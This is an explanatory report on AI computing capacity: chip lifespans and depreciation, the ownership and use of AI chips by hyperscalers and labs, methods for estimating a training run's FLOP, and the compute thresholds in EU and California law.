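Epoch AI tested mean lifespans of three and nine years in its full model. The nine-year lifespan left the total at about 4 million H100e, while the three-year lifespan lowered it to about 3 million. These figures are heavily rounded, so the three-year lifespan may have reduced the central total by between a tenth and a third. The estimated growth rate stayed at 2.3 times a year in both cases.

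### Retirement of working chips

Many chips will be retired before they break. Their use in training the largest models usually ends first. Epoch AI measured the time from each chip design's release to the last frontier model trained on it, defining a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute when published. For five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median was 3.9 years, with a range from 2.3 to 4.5 years.

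Epoch AI measures a design's period of frontier use from the date it goes on sale, so a chip that a company buys two years later has a shorter period of use at the frontier. The period ends when the developer publishes the last frontier model trained on the design, which may be months after training ended. Epoch AI also left out any design used for a frontier model in the previous seven months, since developers might still use it for another. That could bias the median downwards, because the designs that stay in frontier use longest are the most likely to be missing. The sample has only five designs, so adding one or two could change the median noticeably.

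A chip that has left frontier training can still train smaller models or run finished ones, so its owner has a reason to keep it as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Where electricity or space is limited, even a profitable old chip may be worth replacing, because a better one could use the same power or space. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, so a company that replaced its A100s with B200s could get about three times the capacity from the same power supply. Goedecke gives the example of the Titan supercomputer, which could have kept running. Its operators shut it down because the money and maintenance effort were better spent on a newer machine, Summit.

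Replacing old chips reduces the world's stock only if no other company buys and uses them. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, notes that a buyer of used H100s also needs power, cooling, networking and people who can run them. These requirements narrow the market for used chips.

### The dispute over depreciation

Company accounts use a third kind of lifespan. A company spreads the cost of its chips over the years it expects to use them, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. If it buys $60 billion of chips, depreciation is $10 billion a year over six years or $20 billion a year over three. The three-year schedule lowers reported profit by $10 billion in each of the first three years compared with the six-year one. The total cost is the same under both schedules, and neither determines when the chips are retired.

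Before the AI boom, large cloud companies typically assumed chips and servers would last about six years, according to The Star's *AI's US$400bil problem* (2025). In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called the stretching of these assumed lifespans "one of the most common frauds in the modern era". He estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, or almost $59 billion a year (Fortune, 2025).

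Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* also argues that six years is too long. It puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years because the technology improves so fast, though its author invites corrections. The centre's later article supports the argument with rental prices from 17 December 2025, when an H100 cost about $2.10 an hour and an A100 about $1.35. According to the article, these prices are little more than the cost of operating the chips.

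The prices don't fit that reading very well. An A100 has about a third of an H100's peak speed but rented for almost two thirds of the price, so customers were paying about twice as much per unit of peak speed for the older chip. Electricity explains only a small part of the rent. An A100 draws up to 400 watts, and a data centre uses roughly twice the power of its chips, so at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour the power costs about 8 cents an hour. Buildings, networks and staff cost more, but they would have to account for nearly all of the remaining $1.27 an hour for the article's reading to be right.

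The article also cites an index in which Nvidia's Blackwell chips are about 25 times more efficient, and predicts that H100s will become uneconomic in data centres with limited power. Epoch AI's comparison of the B200 with the A100, which is older than the H100, shows only a threefold gain per watt. A 25-fold gain may be possible for particular workloads, but it is a poor guide to efficiency gains across the whole stock.

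Fortune reports that the research firm Alpine Macro, in a reply to Burry, considers the fears overstated. The firm argues that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, and that growing demand for inference keeps older chips busy. With better software, the same hardware does more work, which appears as higher utilisation in the earlier formula for computation. But software for newer chips also improves, so the gap between old and new chips does not necessarily narrow.

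Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, went further in November 2025, saying that GPUs shipped six years earlier were "still running at full utilization" (*The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout*, 2025). She was referring to the A100, which first shipped in June 2020, so the oldest of these chips had been in use for at most about five and a half years. Nvidia has an interest in long chip lifespans, and Kress did not say how many of the chips had failed or been retired.

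Market prices offer a more neutral test. Epoch AI assumes that the price of a GPU model falls by 30% a year, based on anecdotal evidence that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release. The table compares that decline with the value that would remain in a company's accounts if it depreciated its chips by equal amounts each year:

| Years | Market price | Book value, six-year schedule | Book value, three-year schedule |
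|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 83% | 67% |
| 2 | 49% | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 34% | 50% | 0% |
| 4 | 24% | 33% | 0% |

Chips depreciated over six years are worth less on the market than in the accounts, which supports part of Burry's complaint. A three-year schedule would value them below their market price. But accountants set the schedule by a chip's expected use rather than its resale value, and a falling price does not show that a chip has stopped being useful.

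Events in 2026 supported the longer estimates. Epoch AI reported in May that hourly GPU rental prices had risen by about 30% since the start of the year, as demand exceeded supply. By then, Blackwell chips had made up most of Nvidia's sales for about a year, so their arrival had not yet made older chips worthless. A fall in demand could still make them worthless, because owners would switch off their least efficient chips first.

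### If sales stopped

While sales grow quickly, losses hardly affect the total. They would matter much more if new supply ended, as it would under proposals to halt chip production. If a fraction h of the remaining chips fails each year, then:

**Stock after t years = starting stock × (1 − h)^t**

| Share failing each year | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Time until half are left |
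|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% | 34 years |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% | 14 years |
| 10% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% | 3.1 years |
| 30% | 70% | 34% | 17% | 3% | 1.9 years |

The 10% row is close to the failure rate in Meta's cluster, and the 30% row is close to the rate on Titan. Both comparisons treat every failure as permanent, but some were not, so the true losses at those sites were probably lower.

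About 16 million H100e may have been running at the end of 2025. If 10% failed each year, 9.4 million would be left after five years, which is more than the total of just under 7 million that makers had sold by the end of 2024. Failures would take almost eight years to bring the stock back to that level, reversing roughly one year of growth.

The formula assumes that a chip's age doesn't affect its chance of failing or being retired. If chips wear out, the stock shrinks slowly at first and then quickly. Under Epoch AI's assumed lifespans, if the stock had grown by a factor of 2.5 each year until sales stopped, about 96% would be left after one year, 73% after three and 29% after five. Almost nothing would be left after ten years, compared with 35% if 10% of the remaining chips were lost each year.

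Economic retirement would slow in either case, because owners mostly retire working chips to make room for better ones and would have little reason to do so without new chips. They would also have more reason to repair a failed chip than to discard it, so the normal failure rate may overstate losses during a halt.

The available data do not yet show which failure pattern is right for current chips. About 90% of the computing power sold by the end of 2025 was less than two years old. Over a chip's first two years, Epoch AI's assumed lifespans imply a loss of 2%, while a constant loss of 10% a year implies 19%. Knowing how many of the 268 failures in Meta's count were permanent could help distinguish the two patterns.

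## Who owns the compute, who uses it and for what

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. A few large technology companies own most of this capacity. They rent much of it to other firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic, so the largest owners are not always the largest users.

### Assigning chips to owners

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* breaks down the stock of sold AI chips by company. It counts a company as the owner if the company controls the chips, even if outside investors hold a share in the data centre.

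Google's and Amazon's own chips are easy to assign to an owner because Google kept all its TPUs through 2025 and Amazon kept all its Trainium chips. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because many reach their final owner through a server assembler, and Nvidia's accounts list the assembler as the customer. Epoch AI therefore estimates who owns them by combining Nvidia's remarks about its customers, analysts' estimates and the customers' capital spending.

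In early and mid-2025, Nvidia repeatedly said that large cloud companies provided about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts' estimates help to divide that half among individual companies. For Microsoft, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Analysts put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue.
2. Data-centre products made up about 88% of that revenue in 2024. If Microsoft bought nothing else, its share of data-centre revenue was 19 ÷ 0.88, or between 21% and 22%. Epoch AI uses 21%.
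3. The largest buyers pay about 5–10% less than smaller cloud companies, so they get more chips for each dollar.

The correction for the discount is:

**Chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)**

If large buyers make up half the market, their discount gets them 3–6% more chips than their share of revenue implies. Microsoft therefore gets about 22% of the Nvidia chips sold outside China.

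Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Epoch AI raised the share to about 13% for 2025 because, at 11%, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending, just as AI was driving that spending up. The same check is of little use for Google and Amazon, which also spend heavily on their own chips.

This method estimates the big buyers' combined share more reliably than each company's share. Nvidia's remarks fix the combined figure, so overestimating one company's purchases usually means underestimating another's. There is even less evidence about who buys AMD's chips, and it comes mainly from one research firm's estimate that Meta bought about half of the units of AMD's main AI chip sold in 2024 and Microsoft about 30%.

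### The largest owners

The five largest US owners of AI computing power are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, often called hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) put their combined share of the world total at over 70%. In one edition of Epoch AI's data, that share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. In another, it rose from about 60% to about two-thirds. The editions differ by almost 1 million H100e at the end of 2025. Part of the rise may come from the early data leaving out Google's older TPUs.

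Google owns about 5 million H100e, or a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that is in TPUs, with a 90% range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world total, less than any leading hyperscaler. The Chinese share excludes smuggled chips, which the dataset's first edition counted under sales to unidentified owners.

About a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips belongs to owners other than these groups and the two smaller owners that Epoch AI tracks separately, xAI and CoreWeave. Many of these other owners are "neoclouds", younger cloud companies that specialise in AI chips. Government-backed projects outside the United States also buy many chips. Nvidia calls this market "sovereign AI" and says it provided 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Tesla reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025.

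The dataset assigns chips to companies but does not record which country the chips are in. US hyperscalers often build data centres abroad, so their 71% share cannot be taken as the share of chips located in the United States.

### From owners to users

Hyperscalers use their chips in three main ways: renting them to customers, supplying their own AI laboratories, and running products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI cannot say which uses the most chips.

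OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. In 2025 OpenAI rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI launched a second dataset in September 2026 to measure the computing capacity available to such developers, described in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It covers chips available for research, training and inference, including rented chips that are idle, so it doesn't measure how much computation the developers perform.

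Ownership and usage figures for compute can differ widely. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100e. Its owner is SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors. The deal moved this compute from xAI to Anthropic in the usage figures but left the ownership figures unchanged.

### Converting electrical power into H100e

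Developers rarely disclose how many chips they use, but OpenAI has disclosed its capacity in terms of electrical power. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Friar (2026), gave the figures as 0.2 gigawatts (GW) in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and about 1.9 GW in 2025. Epoch AI treats these as year-end values.

The conversion in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rests on this relation:

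**H100e = IT power ÷ IT power per chip × H100e per chip**

IT power is the power that computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other building loads. The figure for each chip includes its share of the server's power, plus about 14% for other equipment such as network switches. For example, an H100 accounts for 1,275 watts at the server level, or about 1,453 watts with the other equipment included.

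| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips per megawatt | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 926 W | 1,080 | 340 |
| H100 or H200 | 1,453 W | 688 | 688 |
| Blackwell (GB200) | 2,090 W | 478 | 1,210 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 1,148 | 754 |

The estimate of OpenAI's compute depends on its mix of chips. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts. Epoch AI assumes that the mix OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales outside China, after allowing for the installation delay. This gives about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell at the end of 2025, or 945 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying by 1,900 megawatts gives 1.8 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes older chips and the uncertainties in each input, gives 1.74 million.

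| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated capacity | H100e per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 H100e | 515 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 H100e | 643 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 H100e | 917 |

OpenAI's power grew 9.5-fold in two years, while its estimated computing capacity grew about 17-fold.

Rounding affects the first year's estimate most, because "0.2 GW" could mean anything from 0.15 to 0.25 GW. The 2025 estimate depends more on whether OpenAI meant IT power or the power used by whole buildings, which can be 1.1 to 1.7 times as much. Epoch AI gives a 90% probability that OpenAI meant IT power. If it meant whole buildings, the 2025 estimate could fall to just over 1 million H100e.

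CoreWeave's accounts are a good check on the power figures because they include both chips and megawatts. In 2024 it added 197,000 GPUs, nearly all H100s or H200s, and 290 megawatts. Epoch AI calculates this as 1,472 watts per chip, within about 1% of the figure in the table.

Spending offers a second route to OpenAI's capacity:

**H100e = yearly rate of spending ÷ (price per H100e-hour × 8,760 hours)**

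OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Its spending was rising quickly, so the annualized rate in December was higher than the year's total. Adjusting for this, Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's compute at 1.64 million H100e at the end of 2025, close to the power-based estimate, and 506,000 at the end of 2024, about 30% above the power-based estimate. The ranges overlap, but the gap suggests that growth rates based on the 2024 figure are less certain than the 2025 level.

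### The five largest developers

The usage dataset covers the five developers that Epoch AI believes had the most capacity. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the AI labs of Google and Meta, and SpaceXAI is the former xAI.

| Developer, December 2025 | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
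| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A competitor's estimate of its power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Known data centres |

The SpaceXAI figure is the most certain because most of the company's chips were at two well-documented sites. The dataset's documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000, from a model that allows for some chance that part of an expansion was already running.

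Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind accounts for about 1.58 million H100e of Google's compute. It starts with Google's 4.98 million H100e and estimates that 69% of it, or 3.42 million, was running. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but some of that half still serves DeepMind's models because business customers reach them through the cloud. Epoch AI assigns DeepMind 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which comes to 46% of the running compute.

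Those two percentages are largely guesses. SemiAnalysis has estimated that DeepMind's training takes about 40% of Google's capacity. If so, training would use four fifths of the half that Google keeps outside its cloud business, leaving little for serving consumers, search and advertising. Either that estimate is too high or Google measures its half in some other way, such as by cost.

The estimate for Meta has a similar weakness. About 1.72 million of Meta's H100e were running, and Epoch AI assigns 52% of them to the AI laboratory, with a range of 33% to 81%. Meta mostly uses the rest to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram users. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, but this doesn't establish how it divided its chips, because capital spending also covers things other than AI.

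Anthropic's figure comes from an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 GW, or about three quarters of OpenAI's power. OpenAI had an interest in how that comparison looked. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, which suggests a wider gap. Two things could partly explain the lower spending: Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and its Amazon and Google chips are probably cheaper to rent. The two Amazon sites behind the earlier Trainium2 estimate probably gave Anthropic 500,000–700,000 H100e, which makes a total above 1 million plausible.

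The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic is also flawed because the two totals don't cover the same kinds of chips. Cloud companies sell access to both developers' models through their own services. Epoch AI counts the chips used to serve Anthropic's models this way, which Anthropic pays for, but excludes those that Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models. Including those chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to 25%, to about 2.2 million H100e.

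In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's running capacity at the end of 2025. The later figures are consistent with this range, since the medians for the three companies add up to 3.55 million H100e, which is 22% of 16 million or 30% of 12 million.

The five developers' compute adds up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the larger total. If installation took long enough to leave only 12 million running, fewer of Google's and Meta's chips would be running too, and the five developers' share would be about 47% (51% without that adjustment). The five therefore probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, although OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding faster than the total. Other chips ran recommendation systems, image and video generators, scientific models and smaller developers' language models.

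### Inference, experiments and final training runs

A developer uses its compute for inference and for research and development (R&D). R&D includes the final training run that produces a released model. It also includes small-scale experiments, the generation of artificial training data, failed runs and models the developer never releases.

The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Press reports said the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference. They also gave $1 billion for research compute, but as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI used these reports, assumed two years, and counted the full $2 billion. Training and research compute together then come to $5 billion for R&D, or 74% of compute spending. The reported figures come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection.

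Final training runs took about $480 million of the $5 billion in R&D spending. GPT-4.5 was probably the most expensive of these runs. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even the highest value for all three inputs gives $1.19 billion, less than a quarter of R&D spending. The conclusion that final runs took a minority of the spending is therefore much more certain than the exact percentage.

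In 2025, OpenAI divided its compute about equally between R&D and inference, according to Epoch AI. R&D compute grew in absolute terms. If capacity at the end of each year was split the same way as that year's spending, R&D had about 285,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2024 and about 870,000 a year later.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares that spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for the models each company released. It matches each spending period with models released one quarter later, because developers pay for training before a release. It estimates the cost of a final run by converting the run's FLOP into chip-hours and multiplying by a rental price.

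A 1e25 FLOP training run on H100-class chips takes about 11 million chip-hours at 25% utilisation, which costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour.

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

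MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is uncertain. Without them, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%.

A company that follows the leaders might spend a larger share of its R&D budget on final runs, because it can copy methods that already work and so needs fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this pattern if its video models are counted, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to test this idea.

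The shares also measure spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because experiments lose more chip time to waiting, debugging and failed jobs. If final runs took 10% of R&D spending and ran at 40% utilisation, while the rest of R&D ran at 20%, final runs would perform 18% of the FLOP.

Developers rarely publish how they divide their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the chip-hours and purpose of every workload and publish the totals. They warn that companies could manipulate a simple version of this log, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

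### Rationing among teams and customers

The split of compute between research and customers can change within months, especially when capacity is short. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models process, was growing much faster than the world's inference capacity.

Some suppliers have limited their customers' use. In 2026, Google restricted Meta's use of its Gemini models because demand exceeded Google's capacity (Constantin, 2026, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*). Meta told its staff to conserve tokens, even though it owned more than 2 million H100e.

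Research teams also compete for chips. Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Noam Shazeer, a leading AI researcher. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*. He left for OpenAI shortly afterwards.

Smaller institutions use more formal rules. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes how the non-profit research institute assigns GPUs to its projects. Its scheduling software combines time budgets, fair-share allocation and time-slicing, in which jobs take turns on the same chips. The institute aims to favour the most important research while keeping the chips busy.

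Prices also ration capacity. The cost of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60% in a year, according to SemiAnalysis figures that Hindustan Times reported in October 2026. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 GPUs, which Epoch AI takes to be Blackwells equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. That is about $4.50 per H100e-hour, roughly three times the price of long contracts in August 2025. The contract may cover more than the chips, but Google has 5 million H100e of its own and would be unlikely to pay this much if it had spare capacity.

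Some AI start-ups are quietly trying to rent out servers they don't need, according to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Firms that signed long contracts may hold idle capacity while others wait for it, and the usage dataset would count those idle chips as used.

### From a chip count to the size of the next model

If OpenAI kept its December 2025 capacity of 1.74 million H100e for a full year and ran it at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, the fleet could perform about 2.2e28 FLOP. If half of that went to R&D, and a tenth of the R&D share went to final training runs, those runs would receive 5% of the total, or about 1.1e27 FLOP.

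The size of the largest training run would still depend on how many final runs shared this compute. Four equal runs would get 2.7e26 FLOP each. If OpenAI instead devoted the same share of its R&D compute to final runs as MiniMax, and used it all on one model, that model would get 2.5e27 FLOP. The same chips at the same utilisation could therefore produce models whose training compute differs by a factor of nine.

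An AI developer can get more chips without doing a larger training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's R&D compute spending was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A larger run would have taken longer, and competition probably pushed OpenAI to release GPT-5 sooner.

A developer also can't necessarily use its whole fleet for one run. Friar writes that OpenAI trains its leading models on premium hardware and serves many users on cheaper machines. Even a cluster built for training may not all be used for one model. Meta built one with 100,000 H100s for its frontier models, but the largest run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000, according to Epoch AI.

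A chip count is more useful for ruling out a large run. The 5e26 FLOP run in the earlier example needed 14.6 million chip-days. A developer with only 10,000 H100s would need four years to complete that run, even if it used the chips for nothing else.

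## Counting the computation used to train one model

A chip count sets only an upper limit on the size of a training run. Researchers therefore estimate a run's computation from either the model's size and the amount of training data, or the number of chips the run used and how long they ran.

### Counting from the model

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training changes step by step until the model predicts text well. Most large language models use a design called the transformer. In a dense transformer, every parameter helps to process every token, which makes the operations easy to count:

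1. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters performs about 2N operations per token.
2. In the backward pass, the training software calculates how to adjust each parameter. This takes about twice as many operations, or 4N.

Together the passes take 6N operations per token. For D tokens, the total is:

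**Training computation (FLOP) ≈ 6 × N × D**

D, the number of training tokens, counts a token each time the model trains on it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe a model that went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes D about 10 trillion.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, use the formula to put its training at 3.8e25 FLOP. That corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens:

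6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8e25 FLOP

The formula leaves out attention, the part of a transformer that relates each token to the others in a text. Attention takes more operations per token as texts get longer, and about 5% of Llama's training used very long texts. A detailed calculation that includes attention gives 4.06e25 FLOP, 7% more than the formula.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so N is the number of active parameters rather than the total.

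### Counting from the hardware

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the peak speed per chip and the utilisation, as in the earlier 146,000-chip example. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, and Grattafiori and colleagues counted failures over 54 days of that training, or 21.2 million chip-hours.

1. Time: 54 days × 86,400 seconds = 4.67 million seconds.
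2. Computation at peak 16-bit speed: 16,384 × 4.67 million × 9.895e14 = 7.6e25 FLOP.
3. Computation at 40% utilisation: 7.6e25 × 0.4 = 3.0e25 FLOP.

This is about 20% below the formula's result. The two figures would match if the chips had reached 50% of their peak, or if the run had lasted 68 days at 40%. A longer run is the more likely explanation, because the failure count may cover only part of the training.

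Erben and colleagues compared the methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both. The two estimates for each model differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The researchers suggest that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean, which for the two Llama estimates would be 3.4e25 FLOP. A large gap between the figures could also alert a regulator to undercounting.

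The European Commission accepts either method if the developer judges the result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The two methods can differ by more than that even in ordinary cases. If one gives 1.0e25 FLOP and the other 1.4e25, the higher figure is 40% above the lower.

One of the Commission's examples shows how much the assumed utilisation can matter. A language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 H100-hours to train, which the Commission converts to 6.5e23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. By the 6ND formula, that much computation would require about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as the Commission gives for any other model on its list. The chips probably ran well below 50% utilisation, or the chip-hours included other work.

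Utilisation is especially uncertain in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. When Epoch AI estimated the cost of MiniMax's and Z.ai's final runs, it assumed 15–35% utilisation for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For reinforcement learning, its article gives 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another. A million H100-hours is 3.6e22 FLOP at 1% utilisation and 7.1e23 at 20%.

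The hardware method is easier for outsiders to check, because a cloud provider may know how many chips a customer used and for how long. Developers are more reluctant to reveal a model's design and the size of its training data. But chip-hours don't show what the chips were doing, so this method cannot easily separate one kind of training from another.

### What belongs in the total

Either method can give a precise total that includes the wrong computation if people disagree about what to count. The European Commission asks developers, as a general rule, to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, also sets out rules for counting in its *Issue Brief*.

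Both count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so using 8-bit arithmetic doesn't lower a run's total even though the run finishes sooner. Both also leave out recomputation, in which chips repeat a calculation to avoid storing its result. A hardware estimate leaves it out only if the utilisation figure covers just the operations the model needs.

**Experiments and failed runs.** Both sets of rules exclude abandoned versions of a model. The Commission also excludes exploratory research, reasoning that it improves the final model only through what people learn from it. These exclusions leave out a lot of computation, since final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

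**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. The Commission counts the computation used to generate this text unless the text is publicly accessible. The count includes rejected text, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count all 100. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget for phi-4, though that model is an extreme case.

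Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse. Otherwise, a company that generates its own data would have a higher total than one that buys the same data. They acknowledge that this fits poorly with the EU's AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count toward training compute.

In distillation, a small "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a larger "teacher". The Commission does not count the teacher's training as part of the student's. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Counting only the student's training therefore misses most of the computation behind its abilities.

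The Commission's guidelines leave some doubt about how the law treats such students. They count later development by the same company as part of the original model's life, and say that distillation makes the boundary between models hard to draw. So a student could arguably come under the same obligations as its teacher even if its own compute total is low.

In reinforcement learning, the updates to the model count under all these rules, but producing the attempts it learns from can take far more computation. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4e13 FLOP to choose each move, 540 times the 1e11 FLOP it used to learn from it. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the games were tailored to the program's current ability and would have been much less useful for training another model. The Commission excludes the training of separate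 reward models, which score the attempts.

Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 1e25 FLOP, into one. The Commission's rule adds up their training compute, giving 1e26 FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest figure, 1e25, because combining models adds less capability than the sum suggests. They concede that a developer could exploit their rule to hide computation.

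**Fine-tuning** means training a finished model further, often for a narrower purpose. If the original developer does it, even after release, the Commission adds the computation to the model's total, but the guidelines apply a separate threshold to modifications by other companies. Similarly, California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model only if the fine-tuning took at least 3e25 operations, according to the California Assembly's *SB 1047* analysis.

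### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP. The Act classifies such a model as having systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to impose fines began a year later. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

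The European Commission's guidelines explain what counts towards the 1e25 FLOP threshold. They are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They also use a lower threshold, 1e23 FLOP, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. For this lower threshold, developers count only the computation that directly updates the model's parameters.

California's threshold is ten times the EU's. The state's SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 1e26 integer or floating-point operations, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The total includes computation from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

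New York has no threshold in force yet, because its RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* says the act included a dollar threshold when it was still a bill. SB 1047 also had a dollar threshold, combining 1e26 operations with a training cost above $100 million at market prices. Whether a model crosses a dollar threshold like this depends on chip rental prices. At 40% utilisation, 1e26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which cost $140 million at $2 an hour but $98 million at $1.40.

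Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold and below California's by both counting methods. For a model closer to a threshold, the rules about which computation to count can determine whether it exceeds that threshold. For example, a hypothetical model might have 70 billion parameters and be trained on 15 trillion tokens. One trillion of those tokens are synthetic, and the developer selected them from 5 trillion that its own 400-billion-parameter model had generated. Generating text requires only forward passes, so it takes 2 × 400 billion operations per token.

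| Computation | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6.3e24 | 6.3e24 |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 1.0e24 | 7.3e24 |
| Generating the synthetic tokens it used | 0.8e24 | 8.1e24 |
| Generating the synthetic tokens it discarded | 3.2e24 | 1.13e25 |
| Training the larger model | 3.6e25 | 4.7e25 |
| Experiments and failed runs | 2.0e25 | 6.7e25 |

Under the Commission's rules, the total is 1.13e25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold. It would be 7.3e24, below the threshold, if the synthetic data were publicly accessible or if Erben and colleagues' rule were used instead. Even under the Commission's rules, a developer's estimate of 9e24 would be within the 30% margin and below the threshold.

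### A weakening proxy for capability

Legislators chose training compute because it used to be a fairly good indicator of capability. When they drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of the computation, and more pre-training reliably produced a better model. Epoch AI, in an article with writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, argues that this link has weakened. Google DeepMind has an interest in the question because such thresholds apply to its models.

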